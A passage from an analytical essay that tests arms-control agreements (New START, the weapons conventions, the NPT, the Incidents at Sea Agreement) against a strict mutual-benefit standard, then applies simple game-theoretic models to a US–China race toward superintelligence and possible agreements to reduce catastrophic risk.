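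China's role is clearest in the end of New START. According to the Los Angeles Times, China's arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that leaving this growth out of an agreement would make the United States less safe. The United States and Russia have 1,550 deployed warheads each. If China added 600, the American total would be about 72% of the other two combined, and if China also reached 1,550, the American total would be half. The first figure overstates China's present strength, because China has deployed only some of its 600 warheads. The comparison is also based on the assumption that the United States would have to match both rivals at once, which many strategists dispute, since a country needs only enough surviving weapons to deter each of them.

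A third power can undo an arms treaty even if the two signatories have kept their word and their own rivalry hasn't changed. Snidal's finding that relative gains matter less when there are more than two states might seem to predict the opposite, because if the United States and Russia save money together, both become stronger compared with China. But unlike a trade deal, a limit on missiles also leaves the United States with fewer missiles when it faces China.

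Adding China may not restore the gain. China refuses to join talks because it has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia. Russia says that a new agreement must also count British and French weapons. Each government wants to include the states whose weapons it fears, but those states have reasons to stay out.

### The sceptics' case

These cases partly support Trachtenberg's argument that the rivals want incompatible things. Laird and Packard saw the ABM Treaty as a way to win later, and Soviet leaders may have hoped for an advantage too. The INF Treaty limited only land-based missiles, which hurt the United States less than a similar limit on sea-based missiles would have. The dates also fit Gray's remark that arms control works best when countries need it least, since all three treaties were made while relations were improving.

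The treaties also support Coe and Vaynman's reply that rivals with opposed aims can still save the cost of arming. The Soviet Union and the United States had been enemies for forty years when they agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. Russia was fighting Ukraine, which the United States was arming, when it said it would keep to New START's limits. It had no wish to help Washington, but it had reasons to avoid paying for another arms race during a war.

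The sceptics' stronger argument is that such agreements may not last. A treaty that saves two enemies money remains worthwhile only while neither has a cheaper way to get ahead and no outsider makes restraint too great a disadvantage. Because their aims conflict, each government has a reason to keep looking for an advantage, as Laird and Packard did within months of offering the Soviet Union equal limits.

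## Did weapons bans and accident-prevention agreements come closer to the strict test?

Battleships and long-range missiles helped determine which rival could get its way, so limiting them usually deprived some government of a chance to win. A government should lose less by giving up a weapon it doesn't think it needs, or by preventing collisions that neither side wants. Similarly, in *Mitigating Miscalculation*, Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) find that modest, clearly defined agreements between two states to announce missile launches in advance have lasted, while broad and intrusive systems have often failed because the parties had too few security interests in common.

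### A weapon the United States did not want

On 25 November 1969, Nixon ended the American programme to build biological weapons. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) gave the new policy to the departments responsible for it. The United States would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defences such as vaccines.

The military case for keeping biological weapons was weak. Germs take days to make people ill, and wind and sunlight affect how far they spread, so commanders could not rely on them in battle. Nixon warned of "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". The United States could also deter a germ attack with its nuclear weapons. Because biological weapons are much cheaper than nuclear ones, American research that proved how well they worked might have helped poorer states acquire a means of mass killing.

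There were diplomatic reasons too, as other governments were criticising the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Charles Yost, the American representative to the United Nations, wrote to Kissinger that his delegation would face considerable difficulties if the policy remained unsettled, according to a summary of the letter in the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

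Nixon promised to give up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. A government that thinks it is in a Prisoner's Dilemma should never disarm first. Nixon evidently thought the United States would be better off without these weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, so keeping them was, in his judgement, a strictly dominated action.

He gave up only the weapon he considered useless. On chemical weapons, he promised only that the United States would never be the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals, which left it free to keep them and retaliate with them.

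### What the Soviet Union did

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 turned this policy into a general ban on developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. It provided for no inspections. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. It employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug manufacturer. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

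Soviet leaders may have wanted biological weapons for a war that had already gone nuclear, though American officials saw little use for them in such a war. They may also have assumed that the Americans were cheating. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. Inspections could have reassured Soviet leaders if they were only afraid of being deceived, but they would probably have refused to sign a treaty that included inspections if they wanted the weapons regardless of what the Americans did.

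The convention passes the ordinary test for both superpowers, but in the Soviet case because the government expected to cheat. It also comes close to passing the strict test. The United States had already renounced the weapon, so it would have had none without the convention either, and the Soviet Union gave up nothing it wanted to keep. The convention could still have left the United States worse off if signing it made Soviet leaders more willing to expand their programme, or if Americans trusted it and neglected their defences. Nobody can say how large the Soviet programme would have been without the convention.

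### Bans with inspectors and bans with compensation

The two other major treaties on weapons of mass destruction ask more of their members.

| | Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gives up the weapon** | Every member | Every member | Every member except the five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 |
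| **Inspection** | None | Declared stocks and chemical plants, with short-notice visits elsewhere on request | Civilian nuclear sites in states without the weapon |
| **Return for restraint** | Restraint by others | Restraint by others, and trade in chemicals | Restraint by others, civilian nuclear technology, and a promise to negotiate on disarmament |
| **Notable states outside** | Israel | Egypt, Israel, North Korea | India, Israel, Pakistan, and North Korea since 2003 |

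The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with the transparency–security trade-off by letting a state cover sensitive equipment during a short-notice inspection, as long as it shows in some other way that it is complying. No government asked for such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well this would work in a serious dispute. Inspectors watched the United States and Russia destroy tens of thousands of tons of declared weapons. But in 2018, the year after Russia said it had finished, Britain accused it of using a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Inspectors can count declared stocks much more easily than they can find a small secret one.

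The United States would have made most of the sacrifice even without the chemical weapons ban, because Congress had ordered in 1985 that most of the country's chemical stockpile be destroyed. Egypt would have given up more by joining. It has refused to do so while Israel, which is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, stays outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state without nuclear weapons may see chemical ones as its best deterrent.

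Syria took the same view until 2013, when a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb government forces. Syria then joined the convention. Joining was better for the government than being bombed, but worse than keeping its weapons and being left alone, which it could realistically have hoped for before the threat. If the default includes that outcome, joining was not safe for the government under the strict test. Treating the threat as the default would make almost any coerced treaty look like a gain.

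Syria later used chemical weapons again. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, point out that Syria's violations did not lead many other states to use such weapons. This fits the idea that most members had little use for them, though fear of punishment may have restrained some.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has to offer compensation because its members give up different things. Suppose a bomb is worth 3 units to a state, a neighbour's bomb does it 3 units of harm, and technical help under the treaty is worth 1 unit. If both states would otherwise have built bombs, each loses 3 by joining, avoids 3 units of harm and gains 1 in help, so it ends up 1 unit better off. If only one would have built a bomb, that state loses 3 and gains 1, so it ends up 2 units worse off. The treaty would be safe for that state only if the help were worth at least 3 units.

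India was close to this second position. China had tested a bomb in 1964 and could keep it under the treaty. India refused to sign because it would have given up its own option without removing the threat it most feared. Most other states had no realistic plan to build a bomb, or relied on an ally that already had one, and for them the treaty was much closer to safe. Egel and Vaynman suggest that agreements among many states work best when most of them give up little by complying.

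Part of the compensation was also a promise of future action. The five nuclear powers agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but they accepted no deadline, and many other members complain that they have done too little. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so they can no longer make a further extension depend on progress towards disarmament. A state that joined mainly because it expected the nuclear powers to disarm may have done worse than if it had stayed out.

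The treaty has survived some serious breaches. Egel and Vaynman note that North Korea's withdrawal did not set off a rush to build nuclear weapons, and that no member left the treaty when the Security Council sanctioned Iran for its violations.

### Hotlines and rules for ships

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct teleprinter link, usually called the hotline. According to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*, they first used it in 1967, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its neighbours. The hotline required no concession, and either leader could ignore it.

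In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. They promised to guard against the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, to tell each other at once about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, and to give notice of missile tests that would travel beyond their own territory towards the other country. The agreement's effect is hard to measure because success would mean that a misunderstanding did not happen.

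There is more evidence about the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had followed each other closely for years, sometimes staging mock attacks or bumping into each other. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew, after several close passes over an American aircraft carrier. According to Air University's review of a history of these incidents, the Soviets welcomed talks because they feared that inexperienced young officers might start a superpower confrontation.

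Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, describes the terms. Ships must stay well clear of each other, leave room for ships launching aircraft, and not simulate attacks or shine lights onto another ship's bridge. Pilots must not perform aerobatics over ships. The agreement sets no minimum distance, so both navies could continue to watch each other. Officers from both sides meet every year to discuss complaints.

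Two years after the agreement took effect, incidents had fallen from 100 a year to 40, according to Pedrozo. No serious incidents occurred in 1973 when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during the Yom Kippur War. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) also reports a substantial drop over the first decade.

Those numbers are weak evidence by themselves. Pedrozo cites a retired admiral's article for the drop from 100 to 40 and does not explain what counted as an incident. The number of meetings between ships may also have changed. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* links the earlier incidents partly to the Vietnam War, which brought the fleets close together. American forces left that war in 1973. If ships had met half as often, incidents would have fallen from 100 to 50 even if captains behaved no differently.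 Relations between the superpowers were also improving in 1972. *Cold War at sea* describes several quiet years followed by more contact in the 1980s, when American policy and strategy changed.

The responses to particular complaints are more persuasive evidence. In April 1980 the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of eight violations around the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that the head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's meeting, which was also due soon after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A legal adviser argued that the meeting was the proper place to seek redress, and the Americans went to Moscow. In 1983 John Lehman, the secretary of the navy, said that when the United States raised a pattern of harassment at these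 meetings, "those practices stopped". He added that, after Soviet complaints, the Americans had changed how they approached Soviet bombers.

Later in 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a South Korean airliner, and its ships then interfered with American and Japanese recovery work. The American fleet commander recalled that the United States protested under the agreement and the Soviets stopped. Lehman and the commander were praising an arrangement their own navy ran, but they described specific changes in behaviour on both sides.

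The agreement did not stop deliberate confrontations. In February 1988 two Soviet warships rammed two American warships that were testing Soviet territorial claims in the Black Sea. In April 2016 a Russian jet flew within an estimated 30 feet of the USS *Donald Cook*, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief Russia US affirm safety at sea pact amid increased incidents* (2016). Two months later both countries reaffirmed the agreement. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) shows they were still holding the meetings in May 2021.

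The Incidents at Sea Agreement probably comes closer to the strict test than the treaties that limited battleships and long-range missiles. Neither navy gave up a ship, a patrol area or a legal claim. According to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the United States insisted on leaving out rules for submarines operating against other submarines. Neither side therefore had to give up whatever advantage it had there. Both could gain from fewer collisions without agreeing about who would win a war. But each gave up some of its ability to frighten the other, which a government may value.

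### When danger is useful

Schelling explained how a state can benefit from the risk of an accident. No government can credibly threaten to start a nuclear war over a minor dispute, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. But it can do something that might lead to war by accident, such as sending ships to block a rival's path. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance. The rival then has to decide whether the dispute is worth the danger, and the side more willing to bear the risk may win.

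Suppose a government gains 1 each time it sends a ship close to a rival's coast, and the rival loses 1. Each visit carries a 2% chance of a clash in which each side would lose 100. Each side's expected loss from a clash is 2 per visit, so the government keeps the ship at home. If a safety agreement cuts the chance to 0.5%, that expected loss falls to 0.5 and the government sends the ship. The rival now expects to lose 1.5 per visit, whereas it would have lost nothing without the agreement.

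Now suppose that each visit is worth 3 to the government that sends the ship. The ship would sail with or without the agreement, so each side gains 1.5 per visit from safer encounters. Safety rules therefore help both states if the confrontation would have happened anyway, but hurt one of them if only the danger was preventing it. Even in the first case, the total risk of a clash would rise if the government sent ships more than four times as often in response.

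The stability–instability paradox, which made one of the earlier example bans unsafe, is a broader version of this problem. An accident agreement is therefore safe only if both sides would make the same demands and run the same risks without it.

Schelling still favoured arms control. Cameron, a historian at King's College London, recounts that by 1985 Schelling thought the negotiations had "gone off the tracks" because strategic stability was no longer their main aim. A government can want some risk in a crisis without wanting weapons that would turn every crisis into a race to strike first.

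### Does safety invite more confrontation?

China's attitude to crisis agreements with the United States supports the objection. American ships and aircraft often gather intelligence near China, and China wants them to stop. In Axios' *The U.S and Chinese militaries still aren't talking* (2023), Paul Haenle, a former White House official, says Beijing wants to change the American military posture in the region and so does not want to help set up safeguards for it. Michael Green, another former official, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that China is wary of steps that might encourage or normalise what it sees as provocation.

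According to the Washington Examiner's *China maintains threat of ‘unintentional conflict’ despite Blinken’s appeal*, American officials also suspected that a rise in close calls was a deliberate Chinese attempt to make the United States abandon its allies and leave. If they were right, rules that made the encounters safe would take away a default outcome that Beijing prefers, so an agreement would fail the strict test for China. These are American accounts of Chinese motives, though, and officials who want more safeguards have reason to present Beijing's refusal as calculated.

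The Soviet case was different because both superpowers wanted to use the world's oceans freely and watched each other's ships. Pedrozo argues that American and Chinese views of the law of the sea cannot be reconciled. He also objects that a similar agreement with China would raise the Chinese navy's prestige and perhaps its budget, and would not cover the civilian vessels that carried out much of the harassment. His comparison of the two navies is out of date, since China had no aircraft carrier in service when he wrote. In 2014, after Pedrozo wrote, the United States and China adopted non-binding rules of behaviour, but the CSIS's *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management* notes that Beijing cancelled three defence dialogues in August 2022, when relations worsened.

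Danger doesn't always produce leverage, however. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days. China wanted the reconnaissance flights to stop, but the United States resumed them within weeks.

China can also benefit from military communication channels. Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* reports that in the autumn of 2020, Beijing misread a series of American actions as a possible plan to attack its outposts in the South China Sea, and American officials used defence channels to help calm the situation. Neither government had created that danger to bargain with it. A hotline that corrects such a mistake is closer to safe than a rule that protects patrols China wants to stop. China does not reject hotlines in general, since it has agreed to set up a military one with Vietnam's navy,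 according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines*.

The evidence on the wider paradox is mixed. India and Pakistan fought over the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both tested nuclear weapons, and Pakistani planners may have counted on those weapons to limit India's response. But NATO and the Soviet alliance never fought even a small war in Europe while both had nuclear weapons. *Cold War at sea* finds that American and Soviet forces mostly behaved correctly in the 1980s even as they met more often. The 1988 ramming followed an American campaign against Soviet territorial claims, and nothing suggests that the navies ran that risk because the 1972 agreement made them feel safe.

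CSIS's *Shadow Risk* describes another way short-term caution can increase danger. In 20 simulated crises over Taiwan, American players who at first wanted to avoid escalation became more willing to take risks in later disputes. The exercise did not test an accident agreement, and its players did not face a real war. Still, it suggests that a year without incidents at sea is poor evidence that a rivalry has become less dangerous.

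### Champions and coup sticks

Single combat and counting coup, which DiGiovanni names as precedents for safe Pareto improvements, were more direct attempts to limit the damage from conflict. The closest modern proposal is simulated conflict, in which the parties bargain as they otherwise would and accept the result of a simulated war if they fail to agree.

In the best-known stories of single combat, the duel does not bring a lasting settlement. In the Bible, Goliath challenges the Israelites to send a man to fight him, on the terms that the loser's people will serve the winner's. When David kills him, the Philistines run away and the Israelites pursue them. In Livy's legend of the Horatii and Curiatii, three brothers fight for Rome and three for Alba Longa. Alba submits after its champions die, then betrays Rome in the next war.

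Herodotus gives a more detailed example from about 546 BC. Sparta and Argos agreed to settle a dispute over the district of Thyrea with a battle between 300 men from each side. Two Argives and one Spartan survived. The Argives went home to announce that they had won, while the Spartan stayed on the field and stripped the enemy dead. Each city claimed victory, and their full armies then fought the battle that the contest was meant to prevent. Sparta won, but Argos did not accept the loss. Thucydides reports that in 420 BC Argos asked for the right to fight for the land again under similar rules.

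These sources mix history with legend, and a duel that quietly settled a dispute would make a less memorable story, so we can't tell from them how often losers kept their word. They do show why a loser might break it, since its army was still intact, just as both states in a token game still have their navies. A duel would also be risky for an army that expected to win a battle, because its champion might lose.

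Warriors counted coup, touching an enemy with a hand or a stick, to gain standing among their own people. The touch did not decide who would control horses or hunting grounds, so the enemy had no result to honour. Warriors also counted coup in battles where others were killing each other. They admired the act because an armed enemy might strike back, so a harmless version would have earned much less honour.

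## Do the stakes of advanced AI leave room for an agreement that benefits every party?

A race to build advanced AI could leave every competitor worse off. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most mental work as well as people can. Some are aiming for superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. The first state to build such a system might gain a lasting lead over its rivals, but it might also lose control of the system, which would harm its rivals as much as itself. Avoiding that loss could benefit both sides, as avoiding war did in the desert dispute.

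### A race that both states could lose

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are not estimates. States A and B race to build superintelligence. Each state values winning at 1 and both losing and catastrophe at 0. Racing ends in catastrophe with probability *r*. An agreement lowers that probability to 0.02. If there is no catastrophe, the agreement gives A a share *s* of a total value of 1, and B gets the rest.

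Let *a* be the chance A gives itself of winning if there is no catastrophe, and *b* the chance B gives itself. Both prefer the agreement to racing if

0.98*s* ≥ *a*(1 − *r*) and 0.98(1 − *s*) ≥ *b*(1 − *r*).

Adding these together gives 0.98 ≥ (*a* + *b*)(1 − *r*), so a division that both accept exists only if

*r* ≥ 1 − 0.98/(*a* + *b*).

If each side gives itself a 60% chance, *r* must be at least 0.183. The table shows how this minimum changes with the two sides' confidence.

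| Chance of winning each side gives itself | Risk of catastrophe needed for a deal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 55% | 11% |
| 60% | 18% |
| 70% | 30% |
| 80% | 39% |
| 100% | 51% |

The minimum depends only on the sum of the two chances. If A puts its own chance at 90% and B puts its own at 30%, the minimum is still 18%, but A will want three quarters of the total.

In the first row, the governments agree about the odds, so any risk above 2% leaves room for a deal. If the risk is 10% and each side gives itself a 60% chance, both will turn down a deal that would benefit them if they agreed about the odds. This is the reverse of spurious unanimity, because the disagreement hides a common interest.

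The governments may also disagree about how dangerous racing is. Suppose each gives itself a 60% chance of winning, but A thinks racing is no riskier than the agreement. A will then demand 60% of the total, and B will accept the remaining 40% only if it puts the risk of racing at about 35% or more. The side that fears racing more gets worse terms, so both have a reason to hide their fear.

The assumption that defeat and catastrophe are equally bad is unrealistic. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the same assumption but acknowledges that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If defeat is still worth 0 but catastrophe is worth −1, the risk needed for a deal falls from 18% to 8%, and to 3% if catastrophe is worth −10.

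The paper notes that correcting the assumption could also make racing more tempting, because a state would have less to fear from defeat. Suppose catastrophe is worth 0 and losing is worth 0.5, while the states still have only 1 to divide under an agreement. The risk of catastrophe needed for a deal then rises to 39%, because a race without a catastrophe would give the two states 1.5 in total. An agreement that gives up much of what AI could provide is therefore harder to accept. If the states could also divide 1.5 under the agreement, a risk of 8% would again be enough.

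### Lowering the risk without changing the winner

An equal division fails the strict test however dangerous the race is. If A would have won safely, it would have had 1, but the agreement gives it 0.5. Giving A a larger share increases B's loss if B would have won. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes the related point that a state might in hindsight prefer the AI race it would have won, even though every state prefers restraint beforehand.

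An agreement can benefit every party if it prevents accidents without changing who leads. Suppose racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and the two states are otherwise equally likely to win. Both then adopt a safety check that lowers the risk to 5%.

| Without the check | With the check | Probability | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | A wins | 40% | None |
| B wins | B wins | 40% | None |
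| Catastrophe | Catastrophe | 5% | None |
| Catastrophe | One state wins | 15% | The winner gains 1 |

Neither state does worse in any row. A state that gives itself a 60% chance of winning expects 0.57 with the check and 0.48 without it. At 90%, it expects 0.855 with the check and 0.72 without it. Overconfidence no longer prevents a deal, because each side expects to gain from the check no matter who it believes will win.

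The check is safe only if any accident that happens under the agreement would also have happened without it. Suppose instead that both states install the same safety software, which prevents every accident the race would have caused but has a hidden flaw that causes a catastrophe 5% of the time. The overall risk falls from 20% to 5%. But if these catastrophes are unrelated to whether the race would have caused an accident, four out of five of them happen when one state would otherwise have won safely, and that state loses everything.

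The state that would have led without the agreement must also lead with it. Preserving each state's chance of leading isn't enough. If two states had even chances, tossing a coin to decide the leader would keep those chances the same, but the state that would have led might lose its place. A check that delays both states by a month would usually preserve their order, but a limit that only the leader has reached would let the other state catch up.

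### What the race models show

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which teams trade safety for speed. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level, from 0 to 1, is its chance of avoiding disaster. The table shows the risk of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas, when capability also ranges from 0 to 1.

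| Teams | Value of a rival's success | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everybody knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, the same as disaster | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0, the same as disaster | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |

In this model of an AI race, the race is safer when the rivals are less hostile to each other. It is more dangerous when they know more about each other's progress, because a leader that knows its rival is close behind takes fewer safety precautions. The model also treats a rival's victory as never worse than a disaster.

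Researchers have more recently modeled when states would hold back. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose to develop AGI at a baseline or an accelerated speed. The first to succeed gets *F*, and the other gets a smaller amount, *S*, from adopting the technology later. If only one country accelerates, the other's chance of being first falls from 1/2 to *x*. If either accelerates, the extra danger reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*.

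A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (1/2 − *x*)(*F* − *S*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger, the countries are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and both accelerate. If the loss is larger, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, and each country will hold back only if it expects the other to. Either way, each country is better off by *c* if neither accelerates than if both do. If the same country would be first at either speed, a joint slowdown passes the strict test. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries hold the same beliefs, so their model leaves out overconfidence.

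Their formula also shows how a safety measure could backfire. Suppose *F* is 12, *S* is 2 and *x* is 0.3, so accelerating alone gains a country 2. If *c* is 3, both countries can hold back, and each expects 7. If better safety technology cuts *c* to 1, both accelerate and each expects 6. As with ships at sea, making a risky action safer can leave both sides worse off if the risk had been restraining them.

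In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give each state a choice between pausing and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Winning safely is worth 1, and the loss from a catastrophe can be greater than 1. Their formulas give these results for evenly matched states.

| Loser's payoff | Chance of winning for a state that pauses alone | Cost of catastrophe at which a mutual pause becomes stable | Cost at which pausing is best whatever the rival does |
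|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.3 | 18% | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| 0 | 32% | 0.8 | 2.2 |

When the loss from a catastrophe falls between the values in the last two columns, a state pauses only if it trusts its rival to pause too. States that are behind are harder to persuade to pause. If the leader has a 95% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, it will pause however small the loss from a catastrophe would be. With the first row's other settings, its rival will keep racing unless that loss would be at least 3.9.

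In a preprint, Roussel and colleagues present this as an argument for a moratorium. But in their model, one state still wins after a mutual pause, and the odds of winning are the same as in a race, so the pause works more like a shared safety standard than a ban. States would find it harder to accept a ban that took away the chance of winning.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is more pessimistic. In a simplified version of the argument, whichever state deploys its AI first gains 1 if there is no catastrophe. A catastrophe occurs with probability *p*, and each state then loses *D*. If A deploys first, it expects (1 − *p*) − *pD*. If A waits and B deploys, A still expects −*pD*. Deploying first is therefore better for A by 1 − *p*, however large *D* is. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which states deploy even though they expect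 to lose by doing so.

The cost *pD* cancels out only because B would deploy even if A waited. If A's restraint would lead B to hold back too, waiting avoids that cost, and the size of the catastrophe again affects A's choice. Tan notes that Abraham and colleagues model a choice made before the race begins, while his model covers a race already under way. His result gives the two states a reason to act together, because neither can avoid the danger alone. One of his remedies is for the winner to share the prize, but this fails the strict test because a state that would have won safely would be worse off.

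*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that firms can sometimes restrain each other without an agreement. In the model, two firms keep choosing how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster that ends both firms' profits becomes possible. For example, if profits would grow by 20% a year in a race and by 10% a year when both firms keep pace with safety, both do better by keeping pace once the effective risk of disaster in a race exceeds about 10% a year.

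Only racing is stable when the risk is low, and only restraint is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, both are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can temporarily hide new capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases the danger, but teams in their model choose only once, so they can't change course in response to what they learn. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can speed up when a rival does, and secrecy delays that response. Openness is therefore more useful to states that already have some way to respond to cheating.

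### What governments and companies say they expect

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the industry to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the American government to support international work on the tools needed to slow development.

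The same people have described a lead as extremely valuable. Amodei has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI can help build better AI. Altman has discussed doing a decade of research in a year or a month. In 2025 Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, urged its AI staff to work 60-hour weeks, which he called necessary to win the race to AGI. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a pause, points out that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion in investment.

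*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) collects several mostly older estimates of the danger from AI company leaders. Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilization at 10% to 25%. In 2015, Altman called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Musk has indicated that he joined the AI race because it would go ahead even without him.

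In the simple model, two governments that each gave themselves a 60% chance of winning would race if the danger were at the lower end of Amodei's range and could agree if it were at the upper end. But his estimate covers the danger from AI as a whole, while the model depends on the part that an agreement would remove.

Governments have been less specific. In 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from the most capable AI. The White House's AI action plan of July 2025 stressed the importance of American leadership. Neither document gives odds of winning or of losing control, and governments have reasons to sound confident in front of a rival.

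Company statements are also imperfect evidence. A firm that describes its technology as immensely powerful may attract investors, and a leading firm may support a slowdown because that would preserve its lead. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of government intervention fear it would mainly protect the profits of established companies. Still, many leading figures appear to believe that a lead matters greatly and that losing control could be disastrous. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing undermines itself, because technology powerful enough to provide a decisive advantage would also make a race extremely dangerous.

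### Would the first to build it dominate?

The stakes of advanced AI determine how much a state would give up by agreeing not to race. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could invent new weapons so quickly that its rivals could not respond. They think it might even escape the threat of nuclear retaliation. The most likely route to this position is what they call "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing their successors, and a lead of a few months could become overwhelming.

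In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that a state with advanced AI still couldn't safely invade a country able to destroy some of the invader's cities. A successful first strike would require a huge number of things to go right without a realistic test beforehand. The defender could use decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its plans by coin toss, which no AI could predict. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop an enemy from smuggling in bombs.

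If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state that loses the race keeps much of what it values. This would make a mutual pause easier to sustain. In the first two rows of Roussel and colleagues' table, when the loser gets 0.3 instead of nothing, the cost of catastrophe at which a pause becomes stable falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Fearon says little about loss of control, though, and says he has no considered view on the threat from AI systems acting for themselves. He worries more that AI will help terrorists make weapons of mass destruction, and suggests that the United States and China could have a common interest in preventing this.

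The technology might also spread too quickly for anyone to monopolise it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* notes that several states could reach advanced AI at about the same time, through espionage or independent discovery. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, critics of Hendrycks and Khoja's position, point out that American and Chinese AI are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the gap could grow rapidly once AI does the research. The dispute depends on whether automated research would widen a lead faster than rivals could copy the advances. If rivals always caught up before a lead became useful, no state would have a realistic chance of dominance, and an equal division might pass the strict test.

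Scher and colleagues think the shared danger outweighs this dispute. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and that neither regulators nor developers know how to make superintelligence safe. They acknowledge that the international halt they propose would give up the American lead. A government that shared their view of the danger would accept that loss, but the halt would still fail the strict test if the United States had a real chance of winning safely.

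Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than its actual capabilities. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that a state might attack because it fears a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon, even if the weapon is impossible. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when states are unsure of each other's abilities, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks speed itself is the danger because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety. If Kreps is right, an agreement that slows development without making it more transparent could prolong the period when states are most likely to misjudge each other.

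Even without an agreement, a government can also reduce what it would lose by coming second. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States prioritize avoiding disaster over winning, partly by preparing to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons.

### Deterrence by sabotage

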